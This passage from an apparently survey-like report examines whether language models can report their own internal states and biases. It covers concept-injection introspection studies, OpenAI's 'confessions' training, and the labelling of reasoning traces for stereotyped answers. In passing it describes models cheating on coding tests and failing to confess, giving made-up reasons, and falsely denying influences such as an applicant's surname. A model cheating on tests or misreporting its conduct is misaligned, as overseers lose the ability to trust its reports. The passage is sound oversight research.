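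But the activations come from the sentences, so a model could get the labels right by working out from the text that 1 means "immoral". Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before they computed the direction. The new direction no longer matched anything in the text, but it was still a real direction in the activations, so a model that could read its own activations should have been able to report it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

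For the principal components, a simple classifier trained on the numbers that the model looks up for each token before its first layer matched or beat the model. The labels were therefore predictable from the input, without any information about what happened in the later layers.

The shuffling test has a weakness, because even a model with perfect access to its activations may not be able to learn an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from a few hundred examples. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on a model that could take in enough examples and got similar results. They also re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models had. These experiments no longer count as evidence that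 models have access to their activations, though none of this proves that they lack it.

### Detecting an injected concept

A stronger test changes the model's internal state without changing its input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this by steering. To get a vector for "poetry", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about poetry, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the vector to its activations.

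To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then identify the concept. The order mattered because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The vectors also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement doesn't explain the result.

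In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had plainly affected what it wrote. The model often failed to detect weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of those without, but just two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. An auditor usually has to ask a similarly open question, because she doesn't know what influence to ask about.

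In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations earlier in the conversation, it more often claimed the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The model was therefore drawing on an earlier internal state, not just rereading the text, although the reason it gave was still made up, like those the stocking shoppers gave. Drawing on earlier states might also contribute to the leniency that models show towards work they have really produced.

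### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

Every injection in Lindsey's main experiment also put the model in an unusual state, so a report of an injected thought might reflect only a general sensitivity to irregularity. To test this possibility, Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight". They left the activations alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every response.

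Outsiders have no access to Claude's activations, so the experiments used open-weight models instead. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the gaslight trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections more often, but they also mistook gaslight trials for injections. Adding "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer didn't solve the problem. With one wording of the question, Llama correctly identified real injections 40.2% of the time and attributed them to the prompt 37.6% of the time.

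Singh and colleagues conclude that success in Lindsey's experiment doesn't establish introspection, and they leave open whether models are capable of it. Their critique may apply less well to Claude than to the models they tested. Lindsey found that injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through Claude, whereas Singh and colleagues got their best detection results from injecting at layers 2 to 8. A change made that early is closer to a change in the input, so a model might easily confuse it with a manipulated prompt.

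Claude's ability to name the injected concept is some evidence that it detects more than the fact that something unusual has happened. Lindsey gives this evidence little weight because a steered model tends to talk about the injected concept anyway, and he suggests anomaly detection as one possible mechanism. Singh and colleagues also cite a study by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could tell that something had happened but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and often named common words instead.

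### The attention heads behind a report

If a model can report an injection, some internal mechanism must connect the injection to the report. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for this mechanism with a task that leaves little room for interpretation. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't use its own earlier output as a hint. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

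| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are averages over six sets of labels, and they overstate the models' general ability because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The results also depended heavily on the choice of labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported an injection in about 87% of trials that had none.

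Still, the models seem to respond to particular kinds of change rather than to anything unusual in the context. When the concept's name appeared in the text without an injection, they rarely picked out its position. Injecting a random vector of the same size left accuracy below chance, although a random vector is just as foreign to the context.

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They found 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that help select the position. To test this division, they took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads'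 position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs during an injection suppressed many of the reports, even when the router heads still carried the position.

A model can therefore hold information about a change in its own state without reporting it. The size of the change is also a poor guide to whether the model will report it. For concepts that the models located well, the main change that the gate heads picked up was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, but the heads responded 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly to a given amount of change. An influence could therefore be large and still go unreported because the model has no good way of reading it.

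Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection and introspection aren't mutually exclusive. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends causally on that change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, so part of the dispute is about definitions. Neither definition helps much with bias. An ability to notice foreign vectors wouldn't necessarily detect a prejudice acquired in training, because that prejudice is present whenever the model runs and so isn't an anomaly.

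### Reports of preferences the model has learned

Experiments on trained preferences come closer to this case. They give a model a preference through its training and then ask it to describe that preference. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters. One of them is Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. Each machine has five attributes, such as noise and price, and the character values it at

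U = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅

where each z is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each p is a random weight between −100 and 100. The training data contain only choices between two machines, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute. Common sense is no help because the weights are random, and the model can't look back at its choices.

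An earlier version of the experiment, by Plunkett and colleagues, used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights their choices implied at 0.54 and 0.50. The reports of the original, untrained models correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on examples of accurate self-report raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on new topics. For preferences that nobody had deliberately given the models, it raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is probably the most encouraging for auditors, since an ordinary bias is also a preference that nobody set out to teach.

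Atkinson and colleagues trained their models on choices but not on reporting, and measured how accurate the reports became as training went on. After 1,000 steps, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the five precise numbers it reported when questioned correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well, but their reports never became accurate, and those of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model can therefore act on a preference consistently while describing it wrongly.

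To find what had changed inside the 32B model, the researchers removed its trained parameters layer by layer. The later version depended on layers five or six places earlier for its preferences. The researchers suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough in the network. In a separate experiment that supports this, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14B model made its reports markedly more accurate than training later layers as well.

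They also tried to identify accurate reporters without reading the reports. For 32 pairs of models, they estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that accurate reports often depend on the same components as the choices, as expected if the preference causes the report. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't establish whether an individual model reports accurately. It also requires access to the model's parameters.

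It is also hard to generalize from washing machines to job applications. The researchers named the five attributes in their question, and nothing biased the model toward a particular answer. In an audit, the auditor first has to think of asking about surnames, and the developer may well have trained the model to respond that surnames don't matter.

### Conflicts between memory and a document

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, studied an influence that arises in ordinary use. When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model tends to answer from memory on famous subjects and from the document on obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata asked eight models 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, and gave them a document with a wrong answer. The models explained their reasoning, rated their confidence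 from 1 to 5 and then answered.

In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer to an obscure question under one prompt but rejected it under another that told it to rely on its own knowledge. The two explanations barely differed, with an average similarity of 0.784 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Pairs with the same answer scored 0.817, and explanations of unrelated questions scored 0.140. When asked about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that he was an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then accepted the document's claim that he was a politician after one explanation and rejected it after the other.

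Jeripity Venkata takes this as evidence that the argument in an explanation is mostly a display of knowledge. But the measurement exaggerates this, because the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, and those phrases would show which source a model had relied on. The remaining text was mostly background facts, and there is no reason to expect these to change with the answer. GPT-4o was an exception because its reasoning did change reliably with its answer, though only 12 pairs support this.

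The study finds more promise in the confidence ratings. On obscure questions, a model's confidence correlated with whether it had known the right answer beforehand, but only at 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Even this correlation doesn't demonstrate privileged access, because another model might be able to tell from the questions which ones are harder. Claude's ratings were also related to its decisions in opposite ways under different prompts, so no single rule for interpreting them would work. Jeripity Venkata recommends that monitors look at expressions of confidence rather than the argument, but a signal this weak can't support a judgement about any one answer.

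In the three models that produced a separate reasoning trace, the traces for opposite answers differed somewhat more (similarity of 0.709) than the explanations shown to the user (0.787). Most of this gap came from Gemini.

### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report on itself. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method it calls "confessions". After answering, the model is asked to write a second text stating which instructions applied, whether it followed them, and where it was uncertain or took a shortcut. A judge scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a coding test can therefore admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

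The method assumes that telling the truth is easier for the model than inventing a cover story that would convince the judge. OpenAI tested it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 88% if it misbehaved in only 5%. OpenAI also reported that training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that the model could already admit to much of what it had done when asked.

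A model that cheats on a test leaves evidence in its code and often in a written plan. A confession can point this evidence out to a reader who doesn't have the trace or the time to go through it. But even an honest confession can't reveal what the model doesn't know. OpenAI acknowledges that a model which believes a false statement will repeat it in its confession.

A model may also be unable to report an influence that its trace leaves out. Suppose the instructions say to ignore applicants' names, and the model rejects someone partly because of her surname but has no representation of this that it can put into words. It will report that it followed the instructions. A judge who sees only that conversation has no grounds for marking the report down, so training would reward the false denial. A denial therefore doesn't show that the influence was absent, though an auditor can still treat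 an admitted influence as a lead and test it.

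## Labelling traces for biased reasoning and recurring patterns

An auditor who can't rely on a model to report its own biases can have someone else read its traces. She needs labels to find patterns across thousands of them. Each label records whether a trace contains one particular feature, such as a doubtful remark about a career break. She can then count how often such remarks appear and check whether biased decisions tend to follow them.

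### A scheme for biased reasoning

A labelling scheme starts with a written definition of each label. People then label a sample of traces separately, so the researchers can measure how far they agree. The researchers test several LLM judges on the same sample, choose the one that agrees best with the human labels, and have it label the whole collection. They examine which labels are associated with which outcomes only after the labelling is finished.

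*BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to find out what kinds of reasoning accompany stereotyped answers. Its traces come from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, a question might mention a rich man and a poor man and ask which of them uses drugs. The answerable questions add a fact that determines the answer.

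The researchers read 40 to 50 traces, used Claude Opus 4 to look for behaviours they had missed, and drafted eight labels, of which they kept six. In this table, kappa measures how well their chosen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with people.

| Label | What the trace does | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | Brings in claims about a social group that the question doesn't supply | 0.84 |
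| Group assumption | Attributes a trait or behaviour to a group without support from the text | 0.65 |
| Overthinking | Shows excessive doubt, for instance by returning to the same options more than three times | 0.64 |
| Meta reflection | Speculates about the purpose or framing of the question | 0.64 |
| Bias acknowledgement | Remarks that the reasoning might rest on a stereotype | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge | Brings in facts about the subject that the question doesn't supply | 0.30 |

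Even people found some of these labels hard to apply. When two of the researchers labelled 12 pilot traces, their kappa for meta reflection was 0.00, which means they agreed no more than expected by chance. They rewrote the definitions and then agreed almost perfectly, but on the same 12 traces. They then labelled 100 more, and the judge's scores come from that larger set. It includes the traces they used to choose the judge, so the scores may be slightly too high.

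They dropped the other two labels because the judge was too unreliable. For "unresolved", it matched the human label 77% of the time, but kappa was only 0.07. For "missing logic", the label closest to a gap in the reasoning, kappa was 0.18. A judge that can recognise a stereotype in a trace may be much worse at noticing that something is missing from it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 then labelled 250,976 traces. These covered 31,372 questions, each answered under two prompts by two Qwen3 models and by GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort.

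### Which labels predicted a biased answer

Ramineni and colleagues counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and also matched the stereotype. In the Qwen3 traces, 9.63% of answers were wrong but only 0.72% were biased, or about 900 out of 125,487. They related the labels to these answers with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a biased answer, and most of the x's are 1 when a given label applies and 0 when it doesn't. Raising e to the power of b gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the label multiplies the odds of a biased answer. The regression also controlled for the model, the prompt and the social category. It included interaction terms, which allow a label to matter more in one kind of question than in another. To find a label's effect in ambiguous questions, one has to add its interaction coefficient to its own.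 Doing this with the published coefficients, for the plainer of the two prompts, gives these odds ratios:

| Label | Answerable questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 7.6 | 17.7 |
| Outside demographic knowledge | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Group assumption | 1.9 | 9.2 |
| Outside topical knowledge | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Meta reflection | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Overthinking was the best predictor in both columns. The researchers left bias acknowledgement out because it predicted the outcome almost perfectly in part of the data, which made the regression unstable.

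They also report that group assumptions, the most openly stereotyped kind of reasoning, were not a significant predictor, but this result is for the answerable questions, where stereotyped errors are rare anyway. Most biased answers came from ambiguous questions, where a group assumption raised the odds of a biased answer about ninefold. The result is a good reason to look for other signs of bias as well as offensive language.

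Trace length accounts for part of the effect of overthinking. Traces labelled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the others. When the researchers added length to the regression, the odds ratio for overthinking fell to 2.5 but remained significant. The label was most informative when it appeared alongside a group assumption or outside demographic knowledge. Up to 30% of answers in those cases were biased, more than 40 times the overall rate.

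### What a warning about bias costs

One of the two prompts told the models to use only the text provided and to watch for possible biases. On ambiguous questions, this prompt cut Qwen3-14B's error rate from 1.30% to 0.16%. But on answerable questions, the error rate rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, because the model often chose "unknown" when the text identified the right person. If the two kinds of question were equally common, this prompt would have raised the overall error rate from about 6% to about 15%.

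A recruitment tool is of little use to applicants if it answers "cannot tell" when their qualifications are on the page, but an auditor who measured only stereotyped answers would call this prompt a success. GPT-OSS-120B was less sensitive to the wording, with error rates on answerable questions between 10.26% and 12.09% across all settings.

The warning also changed how the labels related to biased answers. It weakened the link for group assumptions and made the odds ratio for overthinking ten times larger, though the exact size of that increase is uncertain because few biased answers remained under this prompt. A developer who changes the prompt should therefore check the labels against outcomes again.

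### Biased thoughts without biased answers

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning and answers of five small chat models on BBQ. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or not. For all five models and 11 kinds of bias, the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6. They conclude that models with biased decisions do not always have biased thoughts.

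That is probably true, since a bias need not appear in the text, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased. In the *BiasTrace* data, at most 4.4% of wrong answers to answerable questions matched the stereotype, and most of the others were "unknown". Their method would therefore record a biased answer and an unbiased thought when a model reasons neutrally and wrongly settles on "unknown". No human checked Llama's labels, either. Errors in either measure tend to lower a correlation, so the true link could be closer than suggested by the moderate correlations they found for age, nationality and socioeconomic status, which ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

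They also tested whether the reasoning could affect the answer, by adding one of the model's own generated thoughts to its prompt. Biased thoughts made the answers less fair, and unbiased ones generally made them fairer. Unbiased thoughts from a different model helped less. The text evidently has some influence, but a biased thought about a BBQ question often includes a conclusion about who is to blame, which the model may have copied.

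One of their methods detects biased thoughts without an LLM judge, by computing the model's probabilities for the three options twice, first from the question and its context (p₁) and then from the question and the thought alone (p₂). If p₁ and p₂ are close, the thought supports the answer, and the method labels the thought biased if the answer is biased. This matched Llama's labels nearly as well as an LLM judge did, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the judge. But using it requires knowing whether the answer is biased, which is usually what an auditor is trying to find out.

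### Most flags are false when bias is rare

Suppose a judge flags 90% of the traces that lead to a biased answer and 5% of the rest. At the rate in the Qwen3 data, 72 out of 10,000 traces lead to a biased answer. The judge flags 65 of those 72, and also 496 of the other 9,928. Only 65 of its 561 flags are correct, or about one in nine.

Catching all 72 would hardly help, because still only about one flag in eight would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would make about 40% of the flags correct. An auditor can also save work by starting with the types of question where bias is more common, such as the ambiguous ones here.

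The regression has the same problem. It separated biased from unbiased answers with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.98, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of flags that are correct at each level of detection, was 0.44. Although that is about 60 times better than random flagging, it still leaves an auditor with many false alarms.

Ramineni and colleagues next used their labels to write a prompt for flagging traces. The prompt defines five of the behaviours and lists the riskiest combinations, and the judge uses it to decide whether the reasoning is likely to lead to a biased conclusion. They tested it on GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces they had not used in the regression. The correlation between flags and biased answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.41 depending on the setting, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 for earlier methods.

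These correlations are modest partly because biased answers are so rare. The imaginary judge with 90% detection and 5% false positives would have a correlation of only 0.31. On 87 human-labelled Qwen3 traces, a set the researchers had deliberately filled with wrong answers, the new prompt reached 0.73. Without any description of the behaviours it still reached 0.46, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for older prompts, so much of the improvement comes from asking the judge to predict the outcome. The prompt also shows the judge the answer options, and traces often end with the model's choice, so the judge could sometimes predict a biased answer just by reading which person the model picked.

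GPT-OSS-120B was also a hard test because its traces were so short. They averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, and at least half of the low-effort traces were empty. None of its traces fit the overthinking label, so the scheme lacked its best predictor.

### Filtering traces before a vote

A flag that is often wrong can still be useful if acting on it does little harm. Ramineni and colleagues had four small models answer 1,100 BBQ questions eight times each. They discarded the traces that the judge flagged and took a majority vote among the rest. If the judge flagged all eight traces, they kept all eight.

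| Model | Biased answers, ordinary vote | Biased answers, filtered vote | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.55% | 1.73% | 90.00% | 90.73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.00% | 2.55% | 90.00% | 91.18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.45% | 11.36% | 69.09% | 75.09% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.36% | 7.36% | 72.64% | 77.27% |

Filtering reduced bias without the loss of accuracy that the warning prompt caused. However, the judge was a far larger model than any of the four, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a developer would get by giving the questions to the judge directly.

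Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, reduce the weight of suspect traces instead of discarding them. Their fairness reward model is a network with one billion parameters that gives each step of a trace a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 255,000 steps from BBQ traces, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled as biased or unbiased. If rₖ is the average score of the steps in trace k, the trace's vote has the weight

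wₖ = exp(rₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The setting τ controls how much fairness counts in the vote. A very large τ gives an ordinary majority vote, and as τ approaches zero, the fairest trace alone determines the result. In one example, a trace that treated a defendant's race as neutral scored 0.931 and predicted a low risk of reoffending. Another trace for the same defendant cited his race, scored 0.699 and predicted a high risk. With τ at 0.2, the first trace's vote counts about 3.2 times as much as the second's.

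This narrowed gaps in error rates between groups on three tasks other than BBQ, using 32 traces per decision from a small Llama model. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants shrank by 25–75% without loss of accuracy. When the model moderated online comments that mention Christians or Muslims, the gap shrank by more than ten percentage points, but it had started above sixty. An ordinary majority vote sometimes widened the gaps, as expected if most of the traces share the same bias.

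Ramineni and colleagues tested the reward model on GPT-OSS-120B's decisions about 500 COMPAS defendants. The reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.01 with each defendant's contribution to the racial gap, compared with 0.38 for their own prompt. Each defendant whom GPT-OSS-120B classified as high risk contributes 1/N, positive or negative depending on race, where N is the number of people in the same racial group with the same actual outcome. Everyone else contributes zero. This measure is crude because it shows which defendants move the group averages, but not whose race affected the decision.

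### The biases of the judge

All these methods depend on a judge that has its own biases. One such judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people on 75% of a sample of steps, while people agreed with one another on 88%. The judge called only 21% of all steps biased, so much of that agreement could be chance. If people flagged steps about as often as the judge did, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.25.

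Hall and colleagues examined the disagreements between the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and people. The judge sometimes flagged a step merely because it named a group, even when the step only repeated what the question said. It missed bias that was implied rather than stated. When a model had invented a detail that fitted a stereotype, the judge often treated the detail as fact and did not flag any bias. It also labelled some vague or incoherent steps as biased when people did not.

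Errors like these do not cancel out over a large collection. If naming a group is enough to trigger a flag, traces that discuss race will look worse than those that don't, even when they mention race to set it aside. A vote that gives flagged traces less weight then rewards traces for not mentioning race rather than for reasoning fairly. And if the judge shares a stereotype with the model, it will pass reasoning that relies on that stereotype.

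The reward model trained on these labels has a related weakness, because it gives every step equal weight even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. In another COMPAS case, one trace cited a racial statistic but decided on other grounds, while a second used the defendant's demographics in its final assessment. The reward model gave them nearly the same score, 0.7443 for the first and 0.7450 for the second.

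A judge's labels may also be influenced by knowing the model's final answer, which the labelling prompt for *BiasTrace* includes. If seeing a stereotyped answer made DeepSeek-V3.2 more likely to label a group assumption in the trace, the regression would exaggerate the link between such assumptions and stereotyped answers. Hiding the answer and cutting the trace before its conclusion would reduce this risk. To check whether group names affect the labels, an auditor could swap the names in a set of traces and count how often the judge labels the two versions differently.

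### Finding patterns without a fixed scheme

A fixed labelling scheme can only capture patterns its designers defined in advance. Researchers can instead derive categories from the traces themselves. A program splits the traces into pieces, a language model describes each piece, a clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions, and a language model names each group. The researchers then test whether each named pattern also appears in traces that were not used to find it. According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the categories should be understandable to people, together cover every kind of reasoning step, and overlap as little as possible.

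How to split a trace is a matter of judgement. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* splits traces at the model's own paragraph breaks, as a compromise between detail, coherence and the cost of labelling. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, instead had a language model read whole responses and propose pairs of opposite strategies, such as working top-down or bottom-up. They turned each of the 4,057 resulting pairs into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the embeddings into six clusters. The most central pair in each cluster became a rubric, which a language model used to classify every response.

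Four people judged the results for 100 responses and found them reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on four categories fixed in advance. Each person saw a different 25 responses, so their agreement with one another could not be measured. When the researchers then told models which strategies to follow, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 72.7% to as much as 81.0%. But they retried only the questions that the models had got wrong, so the score could not fall, and a second attempt with no advice would probably have fixed some of those errors.

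A plausible name is weak evidence that a group of sentences is real, because a language model can find one for almost any group. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) collected 44,662 traces from 12 models and split them wherever a sentence began with one of 5,464 common three-word openings, such as "let me verify". Clustering the openings gave seven groups, with names such as "backtracking" and "hypothesizing". They then generated the names and descriptions again from 30 different samples of examples. Descriptions of the same group had a median similarity of 0.660, but descriptions of sentences grouped at random reached 0.565.

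A better test is whether someone else can use the categories. Three LLM judges, given only the categories' names, descriptions and typical openings, sorted 350 new passages into the right category 70–76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) goes further by having a language model propose features that distinguish two reasoning models and mark them in traces from other questions. A simple classifier then has to use those marks to tell which model wrote traces it hasn't seen.

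Tools for this work already exist. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation Transluce for reading the transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, a post about the system. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* recommends checking each transcript separately for the answer to one precise question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and then clustering the answers by cause. Users can split each cluster again until it is specific enough to act on. They can also refine a vague idea such as "sycophancy" into a procedure that a judge can follow, which turns a discovered pattern into part of a fixed labelling scheme. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent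 Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports using AI tools to find cases where models had cheated on its tests.

A model can also look for reusable methods in its own traces. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model solve 1,000 maths problems, review each solution and write down any such methods as named instructions. One instruction is to count possibilities digit by digit to avoid missing any or counting any twice. Giving models the relevant instructions on new problems shortened their reasoning by up to 46% while maintaining or improving accuracy.

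The handbook is meant to improve efficiency, but an auditor can also use it as a readable list of the model's habits. It could also preserve bad rules, because Didolkar and colleagues drew on every trace, whether or not its answer was right, and relied on the model's own review to catch mistakes. In maths, a bad rule will often produce visible errors. But if a model built a handbook from its reasoning about job applications, it might save the rule that a career break suggests weak commitment, and then apply it more consistently than before.

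### Why a predictor need not be a cause

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) separates how often a behaviour appears from how strongly it correlates with success, because a common pattern may not be informative. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) labels a pattern positive if it is more common in valid traces and negative if it is more common in invalid ones. It treats these patterns as regularities in the text, not as evidence of how the model works internally. A pattern that correlates with an outcome may still have no effect on it.

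Overthinking and biased answers could occur together for several reasons. Repeatedly reconsidering a question might make the model less cautious, until it picks the stereotyped option. Or the model might favour that option from the start and keep reconsidering the question because the text doesn't support it. Or some questions might be confusing and cause both overthinking and biased answers. If only the first explanation is right, shorter traces would reduce bias. Under the other two, shortening the trace would remove a sign of the bias without reducing it.

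The results in *ReasonOps* show how much the link between a reasoning pattern and correctness can depend on the difficulty of the question. On easy problems, correct traces contained many more committed steps than hesitant ones, and this difference separated them from incorrect traces with an AUROC of 0.76. On hard problems, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. *ReasonOps* says that hesitation harms performance on easy problems, but a model that doesn't know the answer to an easy question will probably both hesitate and get it wrong.

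Comparing traces on the same problem controls for problem difficulty. In these comparisons, the categories still predicted which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.701. However, they may do so partly by identifying the stronger models. The traces came from 12 models, and a classifier using the same categories together with characteristic phrases identified the source model 79.9% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

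A version of the truncation test could show whether overthinking is a cause of stereotyped answers. A researcher could take traces where a model keeps returning to the same options, cut them just before the repetition starts, and have the model answer from there many times. If stereotyped answers become less common, the repetition was contributing to them. If they are just as common, the model was already leaning toward the stereotype.

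## Checking a trace for wrong and missing steps

Labels such as "overthinking" describe how a model reasons, but a trace with none of these habits can still contain a mistake. To find mistakes, a reviewer has to check whether each step follows from the ones before it. Most research on this uses mathematics, where experts can usually agree whether a step is right.

### A right answer from bad steps

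A right answer can hide several faulty steps. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number x for which x³ + x² = 6x, and a model writes:

> (1) Divide both sides by x. This leaves x² + x = 6.
> (2) So x is 2 or −3.
> (3) Test −3. The left side is −27 − 9 = −36 and the right side is −18, so −3 fails.
> (4) The largest solution is 2.

The answer is right, but step 3 is wrong. The square of −3 is 9, not −9, so both sides equal −18 and −3 is a solution. Step 2 skips the factorisation, (x − 2)(x + 3) = 0, which most readers could supply. Step 1 divides by x without stating that x must be nonzero. Zero is a solution, and the division loses it. The answer is still right only because neither of the lost solutions, 0 and −3, is the largest. If the problem had asked for the smallest solution, the same steps would have given 2 instead of −3.

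Even these four steps are awkward to label. Step 4 is true, but the model reached it through the mistake in step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. The paper therefore labels the whole trace up to each point:

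yₜ = 1 if any of the steps 1 to t contains an error, and 0 otherwise

Once y reaches 1, it stays there. By this definition, the example goes wrong at step 1, because x² + x = 6 doesn't follow if x is zero. Many readers would notice only step 3.

### Building a step verifier

To build a step verifier, a model that judges the steps of a trace, developers first have to divide traces into steps, often at paragraph breaks. In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) instead split traces at words such as "So" and "Wait", because these tend to mark a logical transition. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models locate their first error more accurately when they have written their reasoning as separate steps, and the advantage grows with model size.

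The steps then need labels. OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels for PRM800K (2023) from people who read maths solutions step by step. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from the end of each step and count how often it reaches the known answer. If 14 of 16 continuations succeed after step 5 but only 2 of 16 after step 6, then step 6 probably contains an error.

Sampling would fail on the example above. Nearly every continuation from step 3 would give the answer 2, so the wrong step would get a high score. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models, the usual name for trained step scorers, also measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is correct.

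A process reward model takes the question and the first t steps as input and estimates the probability that yₜ is 1. The first step where this estimate crosses a chosen threshold marks the first error. The main alternative is a generative critic, a general language model prompted to judge each step. It needs no special training and can reason at length before judging.

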